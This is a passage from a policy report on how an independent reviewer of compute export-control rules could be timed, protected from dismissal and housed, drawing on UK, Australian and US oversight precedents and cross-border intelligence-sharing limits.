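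An annual reviewer on this timetable would have reported too late to inform the decision on whether to keep the executive order. Its first report would have covered nine weeks of the order's operation and come out three months after the order was revoked. Its report on the Diffusion Rule would appear almost two years after BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

A late report could still have been useful for the next law. Congress is now considering customer checks for cloud providers, and California is considering monthly compute reports. Legislators would benefit from knowing what BIS learned from the 2024 survey, whether anyone acted on the answers, and how much work the survey caused. Each of these rules ended or stalled without such a public account. When an agency withdraws a compute rule, the reviewer should have the right to keep reading the agency's files for perhaps six months and to publish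 a closing report. That report would cost little and would not need to be quick.

Some problems also last long enough for an annual reviewer to catch. BIS did not narrow its 2009 opinion on cloud services until November 2026, so an annual reviewer could have raised it more than a dozen times. BIS also left the Diffusion Rule in place for 18 months without enforcing it, and a reviewer could have asked during that time which parts companies still had to follow.

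### Ways to review faster

The simplest change is to publish short notices between full reports. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation already writes separate reports on particular subjects. The reviewer's web page *Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026) links to reports on biometrics, extreme protest groups and special prison units, alongside the annual ones. A compute notice could be much shorter, perhaps four pages on one question.

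For the remote-access rule, the reviewer could publish a notice in early January 2027, while BIS is still accepting comments. The reviewer could report how many licence applications BIS had received, how long decisions were taking, and whether data centres understood the term "linked data centers". But with only about six weeks of evidence, the reviewer might not be able to tell whether a lack of applications meant that operators had turned Chinese-owned customers away or that their lawyers were still preparing them.

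Acting too early can entrench a bad policy, and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, calls this an "evidence dilemma". An early notice should therefore give facts and open questions, along with a date after which nobody should rely on its figures. The reviewer should save its verdict on whether a rule is proportionate for the full report. Ministers might still quote an early notice that found no problems as if it were approval.

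Outsiders can review a technical subject quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, within days of the end of the period it covered. Expectations of speed are also rising. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* remarked that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "quite a while". Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment was open to several interpretations. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and a compute reviewer should do the same in every notice.

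Events could also trigger a review. After the 2017 Westminster Bridge attack, Britain's reviewer at the time, Max Hill, reported on how police had used terrorism powers in the case. A compute reviewer could likewise report when a rule takes effect before the public has commented, an agency stops enforcing a rule, or leading models turn out to be below a threshold.

There would be too many events to investigate. In the 19 days from 19 November 2026, BIS put its remote-access rule into effect, Pachocki proposed limits on loss, Kaplan disclosed that most new Claude models were below 10^26, California's SB 27 appeared, and Microsoft called for customer checks. A small office that investigated all five would finish none properly. Companies and campaigners would also learn which announcements force the reviewer to open an inquiry.

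A statistical trigger would not solve this. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting sudden accelerations in AI progress. In simulations under realistic conditions, it detected them within two or three months, which is fast enough to be useful. But when the simulated progress was steady, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. It can also miss real changes. In the historical data, progress became 1.95 times faster from April 2024, just short of the doubling required to count as a detection. A detection could give a reviewer reason to look more closely, but a law should not make it trigger a full inquiry automatically.

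The statute could instead list two or three events that require a response and let the reviewer decide whether to respond to others. After a listed event, the reviewer would have 30 days to say whether it would investigate and why. It could then decline most investigations without seeming to have missed the events.

With a standing data feed, the reviewer would not have to wait for an event. BIS could send monthly figures on applications, refusals and processing times, and the reviewer could open the underlying files when a figure looked odd. The interval between reports matters because a developer could start and finish a large training run between two quarterly filings. A cluster at the reporting threshold BIS proposed in 2024 would contain about 100,000 H100s and, at 40% of full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. BIS's proposal partly dealt with this by requiring companies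 to report their plans.

Developers could supply some of the data too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor these figures. A reviewer could compare them with what companies tell regulators, but companies may define "AI research" differently.

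A feed risks drawing the reviewer into daily regulation. Suppose the January figures suggest that BIS is treating two similar customers differently. If the reviewer calls BIS and BIS changes its procedure, the reviewer will have to assess a procedure it helped to design when it writes the annual report. If it waits for the annual report to raise the problem, customers may suffer for months from something a public official knew about. The reviewer could reduce this conflict by putting every such warning in writing and publishing it within, say, 90 days. Each warning should point out the problem and leave BIS to choose the solution. A feed also contains only what the agency counts, so the reviewer would still have to look for customers that data centres had turned away.

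The last remedy is an expiry date tied to a review. A two-year limit might suit the BIS rule as a whole, but it is too long for the rule's 12,000,000 figure. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls 36-fold in two years. Congress could let the rule run for two years but require BIS to justify the figure every six months, with the reviewer issuing a short notice before each justification.

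Frequent expiry can hurt companies that build data centres with long-term loans, because a bank may refuse to lend if the limit on a data centre's main customer could change twice a year. BIS could apply each new limit only to new contracts, but customers would then hurry to sign long ones before the next change. Officials and legislators might also come to renew the limit automatically, as Parliament did with the 1974 terrorism powers.

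Lawmakers could try to avoid these reviews by writing a formula into the law that lowers a threshold sixfold every year. After two years, the threshold would be less than half what it should be if the true rate were fourfold, and 11 times too high if it were twentyfold. Because the estimates vary so widely, a person should look at the evidence before the threshold changes.

### The parts that need time

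Some of a security-law reviewer's work is slow for good reasons. A compute reviewer would need to visit several data centres, as David Anderson visited ports, find customers who had lost contracts, and give companies a chance to correct mistakes about them. Some harms also take time to appear. A data-centre company may take a year to decide to build in another country, and a chip smuggler may need several months to get around a new rule. The reviewer should wait for at least some of this evidence before judging whether a rule is proportionate.

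Other parts of a review are slow mainly out of habit. Britain's reviews became annual to match Parliament's renewal debates, not because anyone had worked out that a review takes a year. An engineer can recalculate a threshold in an afternoon. Within a few weeks, a reviewer can usually find out whether an agency wrote down its reasons for a limit, opened the reports it received or answered companies' questions. Holding these findings for an annual report does not make them more reliable.

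For compute, a full report once a year and a short notice each quarter seems about right. The notices would cover numbers and procedures, and the annual report would cover whether the rule was necessary and fair. If the office had to cut back in a busy year, it should postpone some notices before cutting visits and interviews, because outsiders can recalculate a threshold but cannot read the licence files.

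To issue notices quickly, the reviewer must also prepare well in advance. It needs security clearance, working relationships with officials and an engineer who already knows how the main cloud companies keep their records. A government that appointed a reviewer only after a problem appeared would lose much of the time in which a finding could help. Australia took about eight months to vet Roger Gyles and confirm his appointment as Monitor. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls more than threefold in that time.

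## Where to house the reviewer and how to protect it from dismissal

A government that appoints a reviewer promptly can still dismiss them, leave the post empty or stop paying for staff. In 2014 Britain and Australia announced plans to abolish their reviewers of security law, and in 2025 the president dismissed most members of the US board.

### The parts of independence

A reviewer's independence depends on who appoints them, how long they serve, who can dismiss them, who sets their budget, who employs their staff and who owns the building where they read secret files. An office can be more independent in some of these respects than in others.

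The Home Secretary appoints Britain's terrorism reviewer, who mainly examines the Home Office's own powers. Australia's government has had to consult the leader of the opposition before choosing a Monitor. For the BIS rule, the Commerce Secretary would be the worst person to appoint the reviewer, because the Commerce Department promotes American exports as well as restricting them. Ireland had a similar problem because its planned AI office, which will enforce the EU's AI Act, was housed in the ministry for enterprise. In October 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked a parliamentary committee for a separate body with its own commissioner and budget, according to the Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* (2025).

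A fixed term protects a reviewer best when nobody can renew it. David Anderson served two three-year terms, so the government decided halfway through whether he would continue. He kept criticising the government, but another reviewer might have held back. A single term of five or six years would avoid this problem. Technical knowledge dates faster than legal knowledge, so an engineer might serve a single three-year term instead.

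The rules on dismissal vary most. The Terrorism Act 2006 gives the British reviewer no fixed term and no protection, so only custom and the likely outcry stop a Home Secretary from ending the appointment early. The Australian Monitor has had "for-cause" protection, meaning the government can dismiss the Monitor only for reasons such as misbehaviour or incapacity. A government normally needs a vote of both Houses of Parliament to remove the judge who heads IPCO, Britain's surveillance oversight office.

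A minister who cannot dismiss the reviewer can still limit its work by refusing to pay for more engineers. Ireland's human rights commission, which has new duties under the AI Act, asked the same committee for ring-fenced, multi-year funding. A compute reviewer would need this too, because few engineers will leave a well-paid job for a post that might lose its funding the next year.

Staff on loan from a ministry know its files well, but they expect to return and may hesitate to embarrass it. The reviewer should therefore hire its own staff. Premises matter because people can read classified papers only in secure rooms. Anderson's room at the Home Office put him close to the officials he needed, but the department could take it back. A compute reviewer would also hold notes on companies, and companies will not want those kept in their regulator's building.

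### How the US board lost its quorum

In 2004, Congress created the first US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board inside the White House, with members who served "at the pleasure of the President". When Congress rebuilt the board as a separate agency in 2007, it deleted those words but added no rule on dismissal.

The new design had other protections. The Senate confirms the members, no more than three of the five may belong to one party, and members can stay for up to a year after their terms end, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) notes. With staggered six-year terms, about three of the five seats open during each four-year presidential term, so a president can normally appoint a majority without dismissing anyone.

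Presidents can also weaken the board by leaving seats empty. It needs three members for a quorum, which it lacked until 2012 and again from January 2017 to October 2018. Including the current gap, the board has been unable to make formal decisions for roughly eight of its nearly nineteen years as a separate agency.

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed two of the board's three Democratic members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. The official told them to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump, who had nominated both in 2018, dismissed them when they refused. The third Democrat, the board's chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, was already planning to leave. She also lost her post but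 did not sue. Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member who remained.

The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* explains that with one member, the board could not open new projects or close existing ones, although its staff could continue work the members had already approved. Felten and LeBlanc sued in February, alleging that the dismissals were meant to deny the board a quorum and "starve Congress of the information it needs".

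In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them. He found that Congress had meant the board to be independent, and that the law therefore implicitly barred a president from dismissing members without cause. Otherwise, he wrote, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee. He ordered the board to treat both men as members again. The White House replied that the Constitution lets a president remove people who exercise the president's executive authority.

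The government appealed, and on 1 July the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended Walton's order. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges held that the government would probably win. The board is part of the executive branch, its members answer only to the president, and its statute does not limit their dismissal. Courts have occasionally inferred such a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, such as a commission that ruled on war claims. The board analyses what agencies do and gives advice, so the judges would not infer one.

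The full appeals court refused to reconsider the suspension. Eleven members of Congress then argued in the main appeal that Congress had deliberately moved the board out of White House control and that dismissal at will would undo that reform, according to MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025). Twenty states and the Arizona legislature supported the president. In October 2025 the court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar dismissal at another agency, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported.

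The board's staff kept working, and early in 2026 they published a report on Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' messages, which was due to expire that April. They found the law to be one of the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats and concluded that reforms since 2023 were helping to protect privacy. Williams also wrote an article urging Congress to renew the law, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. In 2023 the board had split over court approval for searches, with the three Democrats in the majority and Williams in the minority. The staff may well be right that the later reforms worked, but Congress could no longer read two opposing opinions from people who had seen the same secret files, as it could in 2023.

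The staff could still be critical. Another 2026 report found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little effect on where the bureau put its resources. A reviewer's staff can evidently keep producing useful work for a while after the reviewer has gone, but only on projects approved earlier. The BIS remote-access rule took effect almost two years after the board lost its quorum, so a compute board in the same position could not have opened a review of it.

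### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The case that delayed the board's appeal concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. A 1914 statute allowed the president to dismiss its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

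In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the statute's limit on dismissal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss officials who exercise part of that power on the president's behalf. Voters, he reasoned, then know whom to blame. The court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal and that Congress had relied on when it designed dozens of other agencies.

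Roberts pointed out that the FTC makes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies, and sues them on behalf of the United States. All three are executive powers. BIS also writes binding rules and punishes violations, so Congress could not protect BIS's leaders from dismissal either. The law firm Gibson Dunn expects the ruling to make policy more volatile from one president to the next (*Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). If compute rules change more often, Congress will have more need for someone who can tell it how they are working.

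The justices did not define the limits of executive power. They left open the status of some specialised courts and treated the Federal Reserve separately because of its history. They also accepted that Congress can create independent agencies to help with its own work, provided it does not "foist those agencies upon the President". Three justices dissented and predicted chaos as lower courts tried to decide which officials the ruling covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

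Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that the Supreme Court has since declined to hear Gwynne Wilcox's challenge to her dismissal by Trump from the National Labor Relations Board. That left in place a ruling that allowed the dismissal, but the board decides disputes between employers and workers, so the case is weak evidence about a body that only gives advice.

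The privacy board's own case is more relevant. It was still before the appeals court on 13 November 2026, when Hannah James of the Brennan Center for Justice argued for the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026). Four days later, a panel of that court considered the dismissal of members of two small boards, one of which was probably the privacy board. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) described this as part of the aftermath of *Slaughter*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

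Even a complete victory would not restore the board's quorum. Walton's order allowed Felten to stay until 29 January 2026 at the latest, and that date has passed. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and Williams would be only two members, one short of a quorum.

### Whether Congress could protect an adviser

A reviewer that only investigates and reports might still qualify for protection from dismissal. Its supporters could argue that Congress may limit dismissal from an office without executive power, that the reviewer has no such power, and that Congress only has to state the limit clearly in the statute. All three claims are plausible, but two are weaker than they seem.

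The first step relies on what the court left undecided. According to Roberts, all that survives of *Humphrey's Executor* is its observation that an agency with no executive power "need not" be subject to dismissal by the president. He also cited a 1976 case, *Buckley v. Valeo*, which distinguished the power to sue people from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that merely help Congress to legislate. The law firm Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* concludes that Congress can probably still protect boards that only investigate and report, such as the Commission on Civil Rights. This reading is reasonable, but the court has not yet applied it to any board.

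The second step depends on what powers the reviewer has over companies. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". A reviewer that could fine a cloud company for withholding its usage logs would probably be exercising executive power. If Congress gave the reviewer this power, the reviewer might get the logs but lose its protection from dismissal.

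The reviewer could get around this by asking a congressional committee to demand the documents, since Congress can require them from companies for its own inquiries. This would be slower, and the committee's chair might be reluctant if their district has many data centres. It would still be better than the privacy board's arrangement, in which the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss, decides whether to issue a subpoena. Britain and Australia have no equivalent constitutional rule and could give a reviewer both protection from dismissal and the power to fine.

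The third step is the easiest to satisfy. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the privacy board's members at the first stage partly because the statute did not explicitly protect them from dismissal. Congress could specify that the compute reviewer may be dismissed only for serious misconduct or incapacity. Explicit protection is particularly important for a reviewer, because courts infer protection only for bodies that decide cases, and a reviewer should not decide any.

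The argument is much stronger if the reviewer works for Congress. The privacy board advises the president as well as Congress, and its statute places it in the executive branch, so a court could say that Congress had imposed it on the president. A reviewer that belonged to the legislative branch and reported only to Congress would avoid that objection. *Buckley* suggests that Congress could even choose the reviewer, as long as the reviewer only gathered and reported information.

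Placing the reviewer in the legislative branch will not protect it from dismissal if it also does executive work. The US Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, but it also makes regulations, and the president appoints the Librarian of Congress. Trump dismissed the Librarian in 2025 and then tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. In the autumn of 2026, the administration was still asking the appeals court to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. A compute reviewer should therefore issue no rules and be independent of presidential appointees.

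A reviewer in the legislative branch would probably keep its protection from dismissal if that protection were clearly written and the reviewer had no power to punish companies. The same reviewer in the executive branch seems to have at most an even chance of keeping it.

Legal protection is also slow to enforce. Twenty-two months after the dismissals, the privacy board's members still had no final ruling. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall about 27-fold in that time. A president who cannot dismiss a reviewer might instead withhold the reviewer's security clearance, a decision the courts have mostly left to the president.

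The statute should therefore plan for a dismissal that turns out to be illegal. A deputy could take over automatically, with power to publish unfinished work. Requiring a quorum or a supermajority before the reviewer can act, a common safeguard, would make matters worse. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use such requirements to limit a president's control over regulators. A president has a reason to fill a regulator's empty seats, because it cannot make the rules the president wants without a quorum. But the president may be content to leave seats empty on a reviewing panel if that stops it from criticising anybody. A compute panel should be able to publish even if only one member is left, with a note of how many took part.

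### Offices that governments left empty

Australia's Monitor had for-cause protection and strong legal powers, but neither helped while the post was vacant. Bret Walker's three-year term ended in April 2014, and the government then announced that it would abolish the office as part of a campaign against red tape. Blackbourn records that it dropped the plan in July but appointed nobody until the end of the year. In October, with the post still vacant, ministers were asking parliament for new counter-terrorism powers.

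Roger Gyles, Walker's successor, resigned for personal reasons on 31 October 2016, and the government again failed to replace him promptly. By the middle of February 2017, the office had been vacant for about a third of the time since Walker left. Parliament had meanwhile passed another terrorism law that gave the Monitor more work. The next Monitor would have to complete five reviews by 7 September, on subjects from police searches to preventative detention, as well as the annual report. Blackbourn thought this might be impossible.

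None of this required a minister to dismiss anyone. A compute law could name a deputy to take over on the day the post falls vacant, and let a legislative committee choose the next reviewer if the government has not done so within 90 days.

Britain's planned Privacy and Civil Liberties Board never opened. The government announced on 16 July 2014 that the board would replace the reviewer, after Anderson, who held the post, had complained of working at the limit of his capacity. The 2015 law let the Home Secretary, Theresa May, decide when the board would start, and she never set a date. She offered money for advisers instead, which may have been the better solution, but Parliament had voted for a board. A law that creates a compute reviewer should set the date on which the office opens.

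### A board that criticised Microsoft

The closest American precedent for an expert review of cloud computing, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had even less protection. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents, as accident investigators do after a plane crash. The board was part of the Department of Homeland Security and included federal officials and experts from private companies. It could not compel anyone to give evidence.

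In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people, which Microsoft hosted in its cloud. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that let them forge proof of identity. One victim was Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department licenses chip exports. In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had let the intrusion succeed and that the company's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft cooperated with the investigation and promised to reform.

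A body with industry members and no legal powers published harsh findings about Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud companies, less than a year after the intrusion. Microsoft had reasons to cooperate, because the federal government is a major customer and the hackers had already embarrassed the company. A company whose customer list might reveal a breach of export rules would have more to lose by cooperating.

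In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this board. The members were then investigating Salt Typhoon, another Chinese operation, which had penetrated American telephone companies. There is no good evidence that Microsoft had anything to do with the decision. But because no statute had created the board, the department could empty it with a memo, and the members had little basis for a lawsuit. An administration that wants a compute reviewer quickly could also create one without Congress, but it should ask Congress for a statute before the reviewer issues its first critical report.

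### Comparing five hosts

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is the main American alternative to a board. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. The president appoints the comptroller general with advice from a commission of congressional leaders and the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the comptroller general may not exercise executive power because Congress controls their removal. This restriction hardly matters for a reviewer, though it would be serious for a regulator.

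| Host | Access | Expertise | Speed | Pressure from government | Pressure from industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual in a ministry (UK) | Good in that ministry, uncertain elsewhere | One lawyer with a few advisers | Quick to write, but ministers control publication | Protection by custom only | Few ties, but may have to trust companies on technical points |
| Separate statutory office (Australia) | Strong powers over officials and companies | Small staff | Moderate, but work stops during a vacancy | Hard to dismiss, easy to leave vacant | Low if the law bars conflicts of interest |
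| Board in the executive (US) | Good for agency files, indirect for companies | Can give an engineer a vote | Slow, and stops without a quorum | Very exposed since 2025 | Several members are harder to capture than one |
| Legislature's auditor (GAO) | Good for agencies, weak for the White House and companies | Large staff, including engineers | Often a year or more per report | Strong against the president, weaker against Congress | Companies can lobby the legislators who fund it |
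| Judge-led commissioner (IPCO) | Strong | Inspectors and a technology panel | Quick on single cases, slower on policy | Strongest protection | Low, though companies may turn reviews into litigation |

The British arrangement is cheap and has produced many good reports, but it gives the reviewer weak legal protection and relies on the goodwill of one ministry. Responsibility for compute rules is shared by several departments, at least some of which have never dealt with a reviewer, so a new office would have no established custom to protect it.

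A judge-led commissioner would be the hardest to intimidate. But if the commissioner also approved demands for company records, as IPCO's judges approve warrants, or ruled on appeals against licence refusals, they would later have to review their own decisions. Judges are also used to asking whether an official obeyed the law, while the main question about the 12,000,000 TPP limit is whether the law itself is good. It would be better for a judge to settle disputes over access and for somebody else to write the report.

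The Australian design, with a deputy and an automatic appointment added, suits Britain and Australia best. Australia would not need a new office, because its parliament could add compute rules to the list of laws the Monitor reviews and pay for engineers. In the United States, a separate office of this kind would have to be in either the executive or the legislative branch, and after *Slaughter* the reviewer would be much safer from dismissal in the legislative branch.

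### Whether existing auditors are enough

If a congressional auditor is the safest American host, Congress may not need a new reviewer. The GAO already has thousands of staff, including engineers and people with security clearances, and it has examined the Commerce Department's controls on advanced chips. Federal agencies must tell Congress within 180 days what they will do about the GAO's recommendations. Neither the British nor the Australian government has had such a duty towards its reviewer. Congress can also turn to the departments' inspectors general and to its own committees. A new office would cost money, duplicate some of this work and take perhaps a year to obtain clearances.

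The inspectors general are the weakest part of this case. Trump dismissed many of them in January 2025, and The Washington Times (2025) listed them alongside members of independent agencies he had removed. The Commerce Department's inspector general could also see only part of the BIS rule's history, because the Treasury and the National Security Council, which has no inspector general, directed the drafting.

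The GAO would also have trouble getting records from the White House. In 2002 a judge dismissed its lawsuit for records of an energy task force that Vice President Dick Cheney had led, and the GAO did not appeal. A new reviewer would meet the same resistance, so this problem is no reason to prefer one over the GAO. In either case, Congress has reason to write into the export control law that the reviewer may see the analysis behind any numerical limit, whichever office produced it.

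A bigger difficulty is that most of the GAO's work answers questions from committees or carries out instructions in a statute. A committee might ask whether BIS has enough licensing officers, and get a thorough answer a year later. It is less likely to ask whether data centres are turning away lawful customers, or whether the country still needs the rule. The GAO can start work on its own initiative, but it would have to weigh compute rules against military procurement, health spending and everything else the government does. It also has no general right to read a private cloud company's usage logs.

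Congress could solve most of this without creating a new agency by setting up a compute reviewer inside the GAO. The reviewer would have a head who serves a single five-year term, a separate budget line, at least two engineers, and a duty to publish a short notice each quarter. It could choose its own subjects and would ask a committee for a subpoena when a company refused to provide records. It would begin with the GAO's secure rooms and cleared staff, which might save most of a year. The critics are therefore right that the United States does not need another board, but the existing auditors would not do this work unless Congress assigned and funded it.

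The remaining risk comes from Congress. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half. Congress did not adopt the cut, but a small unit inside the GAO would be much easier to close than the GAO itself, and cloud companies have good lobbyists who could push for that. Congress could fund the reviewer for five years at a time and require the leaders of both parties to agree before anyone dismisses its head. A later Congress could repeal both protections, but only by a public vote.

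## Reviewing rules that cross borders

Even a reviewer whom nobody can dismiss has powers in only one country, while the chips, the customer and the finished model may all be in different countries.

### One data centre and four governments

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents 4,000 server H100s there to the local subsidiary of a Chinese group. That is about 63 million TPP, five times the BIS limit on remote access, so the company applied for a licence, which BIS granted after the subsidiary said it was developing translation software. Over 90 days, at 40% of full speed, the chips perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The group then sells a model in the EU without notifying the European Commission. When the Commission asks, the group says training took 8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold.

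| Place | Records | Law | What a reviewer there could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence file, reports of chip shipments, intelligence on the Chinese group | Export control law | Government files, with clearance; probably the usage logs too, if a congressional committee demanded them from the cloud company |
| Malaysia | Usage logs, the subsidiary's registration, electricity records, permits for chips leaving the country | Company, energy and trade law | Local records, if Malaysia created a reviewer, but not the BIS file |
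| European Union | The developer's technical documents, including its count of operations | AI Act | The Commission's file, but not the logs, because the Commission's power to demand documents covers the developer and not its cloud provider |
| China | The parent's research plans and perhaps copies of the training records | Chinese data and secrecy law | For a foreign reviewer, probably nothing without Beijing's approval |

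An American reviewer could add up the logs and get 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but would not know that the group had given the Commission a lower figure. A European reviewer would see the lower figure but have no logs to compare it with. The group may be telling the truth, since it could have used the other operations for abandoned experiments. Checking this would require the logs, the Commission's file and the group's list of training jobs, and no single reviewer would have a right to all three. Each reviewer could still honestly report that its own government had followed its rules.

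The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. A reviewer is not a regulator, so it would probably need a separate legal basis.

The American files may also be incomplete. Sales of chips to such subsidiaries have needed a licence since November 2023, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May, but rentals produced no licence files until the remote-access rule. A reviewer would therefore find little in the American files about what Chinese-owned companies had trained in Malaysia before that rule.

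A Malaysian reviewer would have a different complaint. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) attributes to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the finding that Malaysia poses a "higher-than-normal risk" of chip diversion. That finding affects Malaysian data centres more than almost anyone, but any intelligence behind it is an American secret, or perhaps another country's, so the reviewer may not be able to see it.

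### Secrets that belong to another state

Under originator control, a state that receives secret information from another may not pass it on without the other's consent. Intelligence services often call this the third-party rule.

Suppose BIS had a British intelligence report that linked the Chinese group to a weapons laboratory. The American reviewer might need Britain's permission to read it, depending on whether Britain regards the reviewer as part of the government that received the report or as a third party. The American reviewer could not show it to a European one. Even if a British reviewer had read the original in London, the American and British reviewers could not discuss it unless Britain agreed.

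The rule has good reasons behind it. GUARDINT's *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, which reproduces research by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency from about 2017, explains that the rule protects sources and maintains trust between services. It also prevents a report from seeming to confirm itself. If Washington passed the British report to Berlin, and Berlin passed a summary back to London, British analysts might mistake the summary for a second source.

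A reviewer who cannot trace reports across borders cannot check whether several of them came from the same source. BIS might refuse a licence because three allies had warned it about the customer, even though all three warnings came from one informant. The American reviewer would see three documents and might reasonably conclude that the evidence was strong.

European countries differ on whether overseers may see information from foreign intelligence services. Eleven EU members had laws on how overseers should examine international intelligence cooperation, according to GUARDINT. France, Ireland and Spain excluded information from foreign services. Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden limited access to it, while Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Romania did not distinguish it from domestic information. The Danish and Dutch laws suggest that a country can let its overseer read foreign services'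 intelligence without those services ceasing to share it.

Governments could agree on reviewers' access before they share any intelligence. In Germany, the intelligence services first draft a declaration of the aims, scope and duration of a planned cooperation. The Federal Chancellery must approve the declaration, and a parliamentary panel learns of it (GUARDINT's *Legality in case of international intelligence cooperation*). An agreement to share intelligence about chip buyers could likewise name the reviewers in each country who may read that intelligence and discuss it with each other. An ally might refuse to sign, or might sign but share less, but the reviewers would at least know what access they had.

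### What intelligence overseers have managed to share

In 2015, overseers from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland began the best-documented attempt to work around these limits. Each investigated how its own country's services exchanged data about foreign terrorist fighters. They worked at roughly the same time and met regularly to compare methods, legal problems and conclusions. The Dutch committee published its national report in March 2018, according to CTIVD's *International cooperation between oversight bodies*.

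In *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018), five European intelligence oversight bodies explained that they exchanged no classified information and that none of them had an explicit legal basis for exchanging data with another overseer. At times they could not discuss even facts that all five knew, such as the content of agreements between the services they oversaw. Information that was public in one country could be confidential in another. Each overseer could examine only its own service's side of an exchange, either how the service sent data or how it used the data it received, so none could follow an exchange from start to finish.

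They asked only for permission to discuss the agreements between their services and, as a later step, to share information that the services had already shared. No overseer would have learned a secret that its own government lacked. Similar permission in the compute case would let the American and British reviewers discuss the British report, but it would not help the European reviewer if the Commission had never received a copy.

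The British surveillance overseer IPCO joined the group in 2019, and that December the six bodies signed a charter as the Intelligence Oversight Working Group. Two Swedish bodies joined in October 2022 and a Canadian one in November 2025, according to *International cooperation between oversight bodies* by the Belgian overseer, Committee R/I. The group's new charter (Intelligence Oversight Working Group, 2025) provides for joint projects with stated goals, methods and deadlines. But it is not legally binding, and members may share information only within national law. Sharing may also depend on agreements between the services they oversee. These limits on sharing remain the main obstacle, seven years after the five original overseers asked for more freedom.

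A similar forum, the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (2024), brings together overseers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its original charter provided for quarterly meetings over secure links and at least one in-person meeting a year, to which each member could send up to eight people with clearance. The charter committed members to help each other share information, but again only as far as law, ministers' directions and possibly the agencies' own agreements allowed.

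That last condition is awkward because the organisations under review can help decide what their reviewers may tell each other. A compute agreement between governments should not give BIS and its foreign counterparts the same say.

Members of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council met in Canberra in November 2024, where Australia's inspector-general of intelligence was one of the hosts (IGIS, 2025), and in London in October 2025. At the London meeting, the British and Australian overseers presented a case of interest to both and discussed the laws on sharing information overseas. Members also agreed to rotate the secretariat, which had been in an American inspector general's office. The council's published summary (2025) lists many discussions but no joint investigation or findings. The next meeting is due in Wellington in December 2026.

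These forums have probably made their members better at their jobs. The five European overseers said they had learned from each other's methods and come to trust each other. But about:intel, a forum on intelligence policy, judged that attempts at cooperation had been few and their success hard to measure. The European project also took about three years, far too long for a review of a compute threshold.

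### When Europe relied on an American board

If reviewers cannot share their evidence, one government can rely on another's reviewer, as the EU did with the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

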